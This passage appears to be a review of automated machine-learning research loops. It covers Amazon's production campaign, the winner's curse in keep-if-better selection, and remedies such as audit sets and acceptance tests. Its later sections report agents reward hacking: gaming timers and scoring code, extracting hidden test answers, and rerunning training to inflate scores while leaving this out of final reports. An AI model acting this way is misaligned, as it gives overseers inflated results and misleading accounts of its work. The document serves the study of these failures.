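All these models date from early 2026. In *Auto-Research Arena*, TPE had the lowest overall rating of seven methods, below every agent with the newer Claude Opus 5. The gap was largest for the memory that a model needs while generating text, which TPE reduced to 17,790 kibibytes and the worst agent to 489. The agents could rewrite the code, for example to share stored values between layers, while TPE could only adjust a fixed list of settings. Such a list can be limiting for goals it wasn't designed for. Because the goals changed along with the models, the comparison doesn't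 show whether newer agents beat TPE on the original task. It also left out Centaur.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

All these comparisons used short training runs. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) describes Amazon's use of autoresearch for its book recommendations. It covers twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments on two systems.

The first system computes embeddings, lists of 128 numbers that place similar books close together. An agent rewrote the whole training script in each iteration, which took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The second system assigns each book a code that places it in a hierarchy of similar books. The agent changed only this system's settings and architecture, and each iteration took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. An iteration of the first system cost about 760 times as much as one of the second.

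Four kinds of failure occurred in both systems:

| Failure | Embeddings (60+ iterations) | Book codes (150+ iterations) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure faults | 18% of iterations | 37% in the worst run |
| Memory decay | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Stagnation | 5 or more iterations | 5 or more iterations |
| Disregard of cost | Not counted | 10 iterations wasted |

The units differ, so the table shows that both systems had these problems but not which had them more often. (A fifth failure, fixation on the given metric, affected only the book codes.)

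Both systems lost time to infrastructure faults. In one, a bug in the embedding code confined 70 million text encodings to one GPU for over ten hours while the others sat idle. In the other, the evaluator couldn't process a larger batch within its 600-second limit, and eleven iterations in a row failed before a person stepped in.

The agent showed memory decay, meaning that it forgot or ignored earlier failures. It trained the book-code model for 100 epochs at least six times, although its instructions stated that this caused overfitting and should not be tested again. Each time, it reasoned that circumstances had changed.

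*Stagnation.* The agent kept making small changes after a direction had stopped improving the scores. In one run, the scores of five consecutive attempts to improve an architecture fell within a band of ±0.008.

The agent chose experiments without weighing the likely gain against the computing time. It proposed an embedding model that needed far more memory than the baseline and didn't mention the difference. In the system that needed less computing, it spent ten iterations on an additional loss term that barely helped.

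### Amazon's remedies and results

The team added a second agent to the expensive system, the Code Fixer, which reviews and rewrites each script before it runs. An earlier version only described the bugs and left the first agent to correct them. It failed because it returned unreadable output 14 times in a row, and the first agent put the same forbidden file operation back six times. In its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have run an eight-GPU job on a single GPU.

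To address memory decay, the file of instructions and findings was moved to storage that survives between jobs, so each new job starts with the findings of earlier ones. A person maintained this file for the book codes. The repeated 100-epoch tests show that a written prohibition doesn't always work. A check in code that rejects forbidden settings would be more reliable.

A third agent, the Criticizer, responds to stagnation, acting only if the best score has risen by less than 8%, in relative terms, over the last five iterations. For example, if the best score was 5.00% five iterations ago, the Criticizer acts only if the best score is now below 5.40%. With a three-iteration window, noise triggered it, and an eight-iteration window wasted too much computing time. The Criticizer writes two to five sentences of advice about a different region to explore, which the loop deletes as soon as a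 new candidate succeeds.

The algorithm also makes keep-if-better stricter. A candidate replaces the incumbent only if

$$s_{\text{new}}>s_{\text{best}}\,(1+\tau_{\text{keep}})$$

The paper gives no value for τ_keep. If it were 2%, a candidate would need to score more than 5.10% to replace an incumbent that scored 5.00%. This threshold protects against some lucky scores, but it also rejects small real gains. Three changes that each add 1% would fail if tested one at a time, even though they would pass together.

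For the cheaper system, the team mostly let bad candidates run and then restored the last working version. In one run, this happened in 4 of 21 iterations. An example with invented numbers shows why the two systems need different treatment. Suppose an iteration costs $1 in the cheap system and $760 in the expensive one, a review costs $2, and 18% of reviews prevent a failed run. A $2 review then saves an average of $137 in the expensive system but only $0.18 in the cheap one. Chandran and colleagues caution that their principle is based on two systems.

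The main result is a Recall@6 of 6.90% for the embeddings, which means that the six books closest to one a customer bought included the customer's next purchase 6.90% of the time. This is 1.82 times the 3.79% scored by a hand-tuned baseline that took four engineer-weeks. However, the 6.90% comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline. Both figures come from stored purchase data, and tests with live customers were still under way.

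The score rose as the team added agents:

| Setup | Best Recall@6 | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent, changing settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent, rewriting the script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| With the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The Criticizer's most useful advice came after several iterations of small gains from recombining compressed features. It wrote that the problem was the input, not the model, and suggested describing each book by the books customers bought with it. Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three iterations.

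One of the agent's most valuable changes was intended to widen coverage rather than raise the score. The hand-tuned system covered only the 17% of books with purchase data. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and wrote a fallback that computes embeddings from a book's text, which expanded coverage 5.8-fold. An optimiser with a fixed list of settings couldn't have made this change. A keep-if-better rule might have rejected it, because covering more books tends to lower Recall@6.

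The table can't separate the effect of the extra agents from the effect of time. Each setup built on the discoveries of the one before, and the full team worked last, on the most developed code. A fair test would start two campaigns from the same script, one with the Criticizer and one without, and run each for the same number of iterations. At 9 to 19 hours per iteration, even ten iterations of each would take 180 to 380 hours of training on several GPUs.

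## Why the scores of winners are too high

Amazon's main result for its embeddings came from the most favourable of 11 evaluation dates, so it was higher than the average over all of them. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The keep-if-better rule selects winners in this way throughout a campaign.

### Three sources of noise

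Part of the noise comes from the selection set, which is only a sample of the images a network could meet. If a network classifies a share p of all such images correctly, its accuracy on n random ones has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a network with a true accuracy of 69%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 11.6 percentage points with 16 images, 2.9 with 256 and 0.46 with 10,000. Scoring two candidates on the same images removes some of this noise from the comparison, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. If exactly one of the two is right on 20% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, compared with 0.65 if each candidate were scored on separate images.

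The random seed adds noise that a larger selection set can't reduce. Training the same code from different starting weights gives a different network, which may be better or worse on any set of images. A lucky seed really does improve that network, but the loop passes on the code, not the trained weights, so the advantage disappears when someone trains the code with another seed. Gu and colleagues used one seed throughout, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

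The results of whole campaigns vary too, because a generator that samples its proposals at random takes a different path each time. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ALPHALAB* with a system from the bank Morgan Stanley, in which several agents plan, write and run experiments. The task was to train a language model with fewer than 100 million weights in 20 minutes, and each campaign had 50 experiments. Five campaigns with the same generator, GPT-5.2, and identical inputs reached best scores of 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020 bits per byte, with a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.025.

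This spread undermines one of the paper's comparisons. Hogan and colleagues ran one campaign without the playbook, the file in which the system collects its lessons, and report that it scored 2.5% worse than the full system. The full-system score they used, 0.970, was the second-best of five campaigns. The campaign without the playbook scored 0.9941, almost exactly the average of those five. Another campaign, which skipped the initial study of the data and the literature, scored 1.091. That is nearly four standard deviations worse than the average, so the effect is probably real even though it rests on one campaign.

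### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose that K candidates are equally good, and that each score has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest score belongs to the candidate with the most favourable error, so on average it is too high by κσ, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 3.4 for 1,500. This bias is known as the winner's curse.

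Real candidates also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the bias for that case. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. The derivation has three steps:

1. The measured scores have a variance of s² + e², so the highest lies on average κ√(s² + e²) above the mean of the candidates.
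2. True differences account for a share h² = s² / (s² + e²) of that variance. With normal distributions, a candidate's expected true advantage over the mean is h² times its measured advantage.
3. The rest of the winner's measured advantage is error:

$$\text{overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

With a true spread of 1 point, noise of 3 points and four candidates, the square root is 3.16 and h² is 0.1. The winner appears to be 3.3 points better than the average candidate, but its true advantage is about 0.3 points. Its score overstates this advantage by about 2.9 points.

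The table varies the noise and the number of candidates, with the true spread still at 1 point:

| Noise | Candidates | Measured advantage | True advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 points | 16 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 point | 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 point | 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Testing more candidates finds better ones, but when the noise is large, most of the extra measured gain is error. Reducing the noise improves both the choice of candidate and the accuracy of the winner's score. If all the noise comes from the selection set, cutting it from 3 points to 1 takes nine times as many items per candidate.

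The formula applies to the best-measured candidate before the loop decides whether to keep it. Keeping only apparent improvements increases the bias when most changes are harmful. For example, if a change lowers true accuracy by 3 points and the measurement noise is 3 points, the loop keeps the change 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages 1.6 points.

### Loops with a held-out check

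Hu and Tang tested this in October 2026 with loops that rewrote instructions, not networks. In each generation, a Qwen language model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop replaced the current instruction if the best new version scored higher on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same for all 20 generations. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K).

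The researchers fixed their hypotheses before the main runs, repeated every setting with eight seeds, and measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. The four mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the measurement. In the table, the gap is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy, and all figures are in points:

| Model size and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
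|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the recorded scores of the loops with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

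In separate runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first generation improved on the version they were meant to replace. Under these conditions, a rule that keeps a rewrite if it scores better mostly chooses among harmful changes.

The formula, adjusted because the loop keeps only apparent improvements, predicted the average bias well. For 72 changes accepted in the first generation, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by 9.1 points with 16 items, and the prediction was 9.0. With 64 items, the excess was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. Predictions for single settings were much less accurate and sometimes wrong by several points.

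Scores overstated the gains from later changes by less than the formula predicts, by 5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 items. Hu and Tang suggest that once luck has inflated the incumbent's score, a challenger has to beat that inflated score, so small lucky gains no longer pass. They call this lock-in. It would also block small real gains, but the experiments don't establish how often.

A biased score can still guide a search. Hu and Tang also studied GEPA, a published system that improves prompts, and compared runs with about the same total number of evaluations. With 16 validation items, GEPA found 91 candidates and its score on TREC rose by 45.0 points, of which 18.5 were real. With 256 items, it found 9 candidates and its real gain was 19.0 points. The small set greatly overstated the gain, but the result was about as good because the small set allowed about ten times as many attempts.

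The risk of overestimating gains is greater when little improvement is left. GEPA with 16 items recorded gains of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77 when restarted from a strong program of its own, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

### From instructions to networks

The bias also affects networks, because the formula doesn't depend on what the candidates are, but it won't necessarily be the same size. Researchers usually score image classifiers on thousands of images, so the noise from the selection set is far smaller than with 16 or even 256 items. However, Hu and Tang point out that randomness in how each candidate runs would add noise and make the winner's curse larger. Their instructions needed no training, whereas training networks from random weights adds this kind of randomness. The share of harmful proposals may also differ for network code.

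The name "test accuracy" suggests that Gu and colleagues computed their proxy score on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If so, the standard error of a score near 69% is about 0.46 points. Their DeepSeek campaign scored 1,519 networks. If all of them had been equally good, the highest score would have been about 3.4 standard errors, or 1.6 points, above the true accuracy by chance. This estimate is probably too high, because every network was tested on the same images. If those images happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no network gains an advantage over the others.

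The campaign's rise from 28.2% to 69.2% is almost 90 standard errors, so luck with the test images can't explain it. But such luck can easily change the ranking of networks with similar accuracies. If two networks have true accuracies of 68.5% and 69.0% and their errors are independent, the worse one scores higher about 22% of the time. If each score also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, that rises to 37%.

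Luck could account for the Qwen campaign's whole gain of 2.6 points on CIFAR-100. The first network scored 27.0%. If all 1,064 networks had that true accuracy, noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points would be enough to produce the best score. The test images contribute about 0.45 points, so variation between seeds of about 0.7 points would supply the rest.

DeepSeek's 69.2% is also no longer an independent test result, because the loop used the same images to decide each time whether to replace the incumbent, and included the resulting scores in later prompts.

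### Human reuse of test sets

Experience with public test sets suggests that this kind of reuse may do little damage. Researchers had compared models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

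Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the best models lost the least. For CIFAR-10, a straight line describes the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.69\times\text{original accuracy}-72.7$$

A model that scores 90% on the original images scores about 79% on the new ones, while a model that scores 95% drops only to about 88%, so the more accurate model loses less. If reusing the original test images had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

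Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, examined 120 Kaggle competitions. During a competition, entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data, but a private part decides the final ranking. In most of the competitions scored by accuracy, the public and private scores were close, typically within 1 point, even for the best entries. The clear exceptions had unusual data, such as a public set of only 90 examples or recordings from seven people.

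A large number of attempts doesn't seem to make a test set unreliable on its own. In a speech-recognition competition, entrants made 24,263 submissions against a public set of 3,171 examples, and the top entries still tended to do slightly better on the private data than on the public set.

Hu and Tang's formula could explain this. The CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested scored from 83% to 98% on the original images, with a standard error of at most 0.4 points. If the true spread between models is 3 points and the noise is 0.3 points, the formula implies that about 99% of a measured advantage is real.

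An automated campaign may start under similar conditions, but those conditions can change. Early networks can differ by tens of points. Later ones are often small edits of the current best network, so the true differences between them shrink while the noise in their scores stays the same. A rule that keeps any network with a higher score will then accept a change that gets just one more image right. Human researchers are more likely to require a reason for a change, or results on a second dataset, before they adopt it.

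The older studies also provide little evidence about lucky seeds. Recht and colleagues used models with published weights where they could, and the Kaggle entrants submitted finished predictions, so a network with lucky starting weights kept its advantage on the new data. A loop produces code, and the advantage is lost when the network is retrained from that code. For a loop that selects on 10,000 images, lucky seeds are therefore probably a bigger problem than reusing the images.

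### Repeating the runs

Averaging a candidate's score over five seeds divides the seed noise by √5, or about 2.2, but takes five times as much training. Few loops have enough compute to do this for every candidate, but most of the benefit comes from comparing the top candidates, whose scores are close. Retraining the ten best networks of the DeepSeek campaign with five new seeds each would take 50 one-epoch runs, about 3% of the number the campaign had already completed. The new averages should leave out the original scores, which are biased because they were used to choose the ten networks. Picking the best of the ten averages introduces a smaller bias of the same kind, so the winner's final score needs to come from one more set of runs.

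Repeating whole campaigns costs much more. Each campaign by Hogan and colleagues takes about 40 hours and $150 to $200 in language model fees, not counting the GPUs. The supposed effect of their playbook is 0.024 bits per byte. With their standard deviation of 0.025, detecting a true difference of that size would take about 17 campaigns with the playbook and 17 without, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. The fees alone would be $5,000 to $7,000, so researchers will often be unable to establish whether a part of a loop has a small effect.

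### Fresh data and audit sets

Measuring a winner again on new data removes the part of its score that came from luck with the old data. *Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a loop at Pinterest, where an agent directly edits the weights of trained recommendation models. The agent searches with data from a development day, measures large effects again on separate days, and discards any edit whose effect changes direction. It never uses a third group of days to guide the search.

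Among the edits that changed recall by more than 1 point on the development day, 23% had the opposite effect on another day. Some of these reversals may reflect real changes in what users wanted, but the edits were still unreliable. Still, the best edited model found 15.0 percentage points more of the relevant items on the held-out days, and users in live tests saved 8.4% to 10.7% more items from the edited source.

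Pinterest collects new data every day, but Recht and colleagues found it very hard to collect new images for CIFAR-10 that matched the old ones.

Using fresh items for every decision can reduce the real improvement. In a small experiment with three seeds, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set in each generation. The loops accepted twice as many changes, but the held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The incumbent's inflated score makes it harder for harmful changes to be accepted. New items remove that inflation but leave each comparison as noisy as before, so more harmful changes can pass by chance.

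An option that needs fewer evaluations is to keep a small audit set and score only the starting candidate and the final incumbent on it. With 16 selection items, the gains recorded in Hu and Tang's loops had a typical error of 15.5 points. An audit on 64 unused items reduced this to 5.7 points and removed the average bias. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth as many as the search used. Shrinking each measured gain by an estimate of h² takes no extra evaluations and removed most of the average bias, but it was wrong by up to 8.5 points in individual settings.

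An audit set has to be large enough to detect the bias in question. With 256 selection items, the loops' own figures had a typical error of 4.7 points, while the 64-item audit had a typical error of 6.7. For a network near 69%, an audit on 500 images has a standard error of 2.1 points, which is too large to detect an overstatement of 1.6 points. With 5,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.65 points. Scoring the extra images takes little computing time, but they have to be removed from the training or selection data.

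An audit corrects the reported gain but doesn't improve the network. It works only while its results stay out of the loop. If people rerun the campaign until the audit score looks good, the audit set becomes a second selection set. Kaggle prevents this by hiding the private scores until the competition ends. A less strict scheme lets the loop query the held-out set, but reveals the score, with random noise added, only if it differs from the selection score by more than a set margin. Both methods withhold information that could have helped the developers during the search.

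### Acceptance tests

A loop can require stronger evidence before it replaces the incumbent, instead of correcting the score afterwards. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The loop scores the candidate and the incumbent on the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. An item that only the candidate gets right multiplies the stake by 1.5, and an item that only the incumbent gets right halves it. The candidate replaces the incumbent if the stake reaches 20.

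Eight straight wins are enough to bring the stake above 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the loop checks the stake, so the loop can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that rewrote their instructions, using 40 items for selection. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it brought a large gain. Keep-if-better made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on fresh items. PACE made only the one useful change and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, where no large improvement was available and the models' answers were partly random,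 keep-if-better made 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless, while PACE made fewer than one.

The 5% limit on the chance of accepting a useless candidate applies to each candidate separately, so a campaign that tests 1,000 useless candidates could still accept up to 50 of them on average. PACE also misses some real gains. When the harmful sentence was milder, PACE gained 14 points, while keep-if-better gained 18.

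Hu and Tang found no benefit from stricter rules over whole runs. With 16 items, they compared keep-if-better with three alternatives:

- *A standard paired test at the 5% level.* It gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points of held-out gain on the two TREC settings. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted 2 changes, compared with 22 for keep-if-better.
- *Choosing on one half of the items and confirming on the other.* Its final accuracy was 1.6 points lower on average, which could be chance.
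- *A Bayesian rule that used results from a pilot run.* It ended 2.1 points lower (p = 0.06), although it had beaten keep-if-better by 0.77 points per decision when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. ZayxShawn planted one large improvement, which even a strict test can detect. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC made much of their progress in several steps, and a strict test on 16 items rejects most steps. Lock-in may also have given the keep-if-better rule some of the protection that a stricter rule would add.

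Hu and Tang also derive how large a threshold should be. If the average change has a true effect of μ and the errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision is

$$\tau=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Suppose the average edit lowers the true score by 0.5 points and the true effects of edits have a spread of 1 point. The loop should then keep an edit only if its measured gain is at least 4.5 points when the noise is 3 points, or at least 0.5 points when the noise is 1 point. Amazon's rule also required a minimum gain, and by this formula the right minimum depends on the noise, which a team has to measure first. Keeping every edit that scores better is the best rule only if the average edit does no harm.

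An acceptance test for a network's code needs a pair of training runs for each bet, with a new seed every time. PACE could instead bet on each of 10,000 images, but it would then test whether two trained networks differ, and a lucky seed is enough to make them differ. With pairs of runs, eight straight wins would take 16 training runs, which is practical for a candidate that trains in 30 seconds but hardly for one that takes 19 hours.

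### Reporting after the search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes how the final result is reported without changing the search. Its method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates when the search ends and scores all of them on items that the search never used. It splits these items in half ten times. In each split, it uses one half to set a weight for each candidate, then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half. SIREN reports the mean over the ten splits, with a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

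In tests with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, the best candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting, which, with the published settings, gives a candidate with 70% accuracy only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 60%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, so part of the gap between it and the best score is the winner's real advantage.

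Another method in the same comparison estimates the bias better. It picks the single best candidate on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages over the ten splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best candidate's score on all the items. This gap may slightly exaggerate the bias, because choosing on half the items sometimes picks a worse candidate. This simpler method is also more useful for a loop that will deploy one network, because it estimates how well a network chosen this way will perform on new data.

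## When the score stops measuring what matters

Retraining a network with new seeds and scoring it on fresh images corrects for luck, but it doesn't help when a precise score measures the wrong thing. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

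Suppose a candidate raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61% to 65% after one epoch. This could happen in at least three ways without the network being better. The candidate may have dropped a technique that would have helped in a full-length run. In that case, the one-epoch gain is real and the agent did what it was asked to do, but the metric is flawed and needs improving. The candidate's training code may instead have read the validation images, which breaks the rules of the test. Or the agent may have trained the same network with ten seeds and credited the best result to a new layer, which is misreporting. These last two problems call for better controls on the agent.

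### Amazon's shrinking clusters

In the book-code system that Amazon tuned with autoresearch, each book has a code made of several numbers. Books that share the first number form a broad cluster, and books that share the first two form a narrower one inside it. Chandran and colleagues scored this hierarchy by its weighted coherence:

$$0.5\,L_1+0.3\,L_2+0.2\,L_3$$

Each L is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of books in the same cluster at that level. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. The first level has the largest weight because customers encounter it most often.

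Smaller clusters raise this score almost automatically. Suppose there are two books on sailing and two on baking, with a similarity of 0.9 within a subject and 0.2 between subjects. As one cluster, they form two similar pairs and four dissimilar ones, for an average of 0.43. Splitting them by subject raises the average to 0.9. That split is useful, but the score can also rise when bread is separated from cakes, then rye from sourdough, until the clusters are too small to browse.

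An agent can cause this with a single setting, the codebook size, which is the number of codes available at each level. With an invented catalogue of two million books, the average cluster sizes are:

| Codes per level | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40,000 books | 800 books | 16 books |
| 200 | 10,000 books | 50 books | under 1 book |

If the larger codebook raised the three similarities from 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, weighted coherence would rise from 0.52 to 0.64, even though the third level had become useless.

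Amazon's agent took this route, and the deeper levels collapsed into clusters of one book. The team responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of how usable the clusters were. The team also tracked genre purity, roughly how well a cluster keeps to one genre. None of the 15 runs, which totaled more than 150 iterations, met all three targets for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size.

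Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict is inherent in the problem and that tuning can't remove it. This is plausible for coherence and cluster size, since by the arithmetic above, improving one tends to worsen the other. But 150 iterations by an agent that was mainly optimizing coherence are weak evidence that no acceptable compromise exists. The team eventually handled part of the task with a fixed processing step outside the model.

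The flaw also makes the system's main result harder to interpret. Weighted coherence rose from 0.348 for the hand-tuned version to 0.735, but a larger codebook was among the early changes that all later phases kept. Some of the gain may therefore come from smaller clusters. A comparison at equal cluster sizes would show whether it does. The paper's score for random assignment, 0.26, doesn't show this, because random groups have about the same average similarity whatever their size.

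Chandran and colleagues trace the problem to the agent, which treated the metric as the truth rather than as a design choice. But the team seems mostly responsible, because it chose the metric, told the agent to raise it and let it change the codebook size. A classical optimiser would have done the same, and nobody would call it fixated. The agent would deserve more of the blame if it had known what the clusters were for and ignored that.

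The team later added that information to the instructions, reported several metrics to the agent and had people check the results between runs. These steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They were still worth taking because agents sometimes act on information about the wider goal. For example, the agent that noticed the missing books in the embedding system could do so only because its instructions included statistics about the data.

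### Breaking the rules of the test

Researchers often use the term "reward hacking" for when a model raises its score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that develop machine-learning models, separates two forms. Evaluator tampering means changing the code that computes or reports the score, and leakage means using held-out data or labels during training. The benchmark records both the score reported in the agent's workspace and the true score, so researchers can measure the difference.

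*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, provides some of the clearest evidence. It describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. On one task, o3 gamed the score in every run. This behaviour, known as reward hacking, was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function made it easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to the possibility of bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran in a different setup, so the visibility of the scoring code may not explain the whole difference.

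A year later, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as any success that came from a bug in the test environment or a forbidden strategy. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when those attempts were left out. METR considers none of these figures reliable, and reports that the model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had tested in that setup.

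In two of METR's examples, the model obtained information about hidden tests and extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. This resembles leakage, but these were software tasks, so the model could use the answers directly without training on them.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, from the research group Fulcrum, describes a test closer to network design. Agents had to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one graphics card. Claude Fable 5 started from the record of 1.98 seconds. It improved on its starting point by 22.0%, according to the timer available during the search. After an audit removed the changes that only affected the measurement, its best run was 7.6% faster than the record. The two percentages come from different timing setups, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the gaming.

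Most of the 7.6% gain came from a real idea, training on smaller images at first and on full-sized ones later. The rest came from Fable moving preparatory work outside the timed part of the program, pausing before timing so that the card could cool, and resubmitting the same program to try to get a faster machine. Fable sought faster hardware deliberately, whereas the scores of SkyPilot's agent differed between two types of card by accident.

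In its notes, Fable called changes to the algorithm "genuine" but didn't use that word for the cooling pause or the search for fast machines. But it presented the untimed preparation as a proper technique, although the starting program's time had included that work. When the rules don't settle such a point, it is partly a matter of judgement whether the agent broke a rule or the metric had a gap.

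The loop encouraged some of this behaviour. In several runs, Fable declared its work complete, received an automatic instruction to keep improving until the budget ran out, and then turned to tricks that made no real difference to training. Letting the agent stop early would have removed that pressure.

Instructions can help too, depending on their wording. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project by a single person, found that o3 gamed the training-speed task in all ten runs, according to a language model that judged the transcripts. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but adding more detail about the situation reduced the number of gamed runs to three in ten. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The result covers only one task and one older model.

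*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports a similar effect from early, unrepeated trials. Agents were less likely to cheat when they had strict instructions to follow a scientific process and worked within software that limited their freedom. The trials also suggested that agents cheat less on very open-ended tasks, because they can always find another small legitimate change to make. A low rate of cheating on such tasks may therefore be weak evidence of what an agent would do once it ran out of easy changes.

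### Claims that go further than the results

An agent can follow the rules and still give a misleading account of its work. The research group Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 with InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a training method for language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

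On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the legitimate part of the method, it achieved 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents' own reports gave a better impression of their work than the transcripts did. When progress stalled, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's working notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol's report didn't mention them.

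Both reports also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they built on. Owen and Bye note that few of the statements were directly false. The problem was what the reports left out, which is harder to check automatically than a wrong number.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also failed to match the method's performance. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, which its report did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad experiments. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, so the 15% is not a general estimate of how agents compare with researchers.

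ResearchArena covers many more topics but earlier models. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents choose ideas, run experiments and write papers on 13 subjects in computer science. Each agent made three attempts at each subject, for a total of 117 papers. An automated reviewer first scored each submission from 0 to 10, based on the paper alone. Then the three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and two of the researchers inspected each one by hand.

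| Agent and model | Score, paper only | Score with code and logs | Paper contradicts its code or results | Papers with faulty or invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
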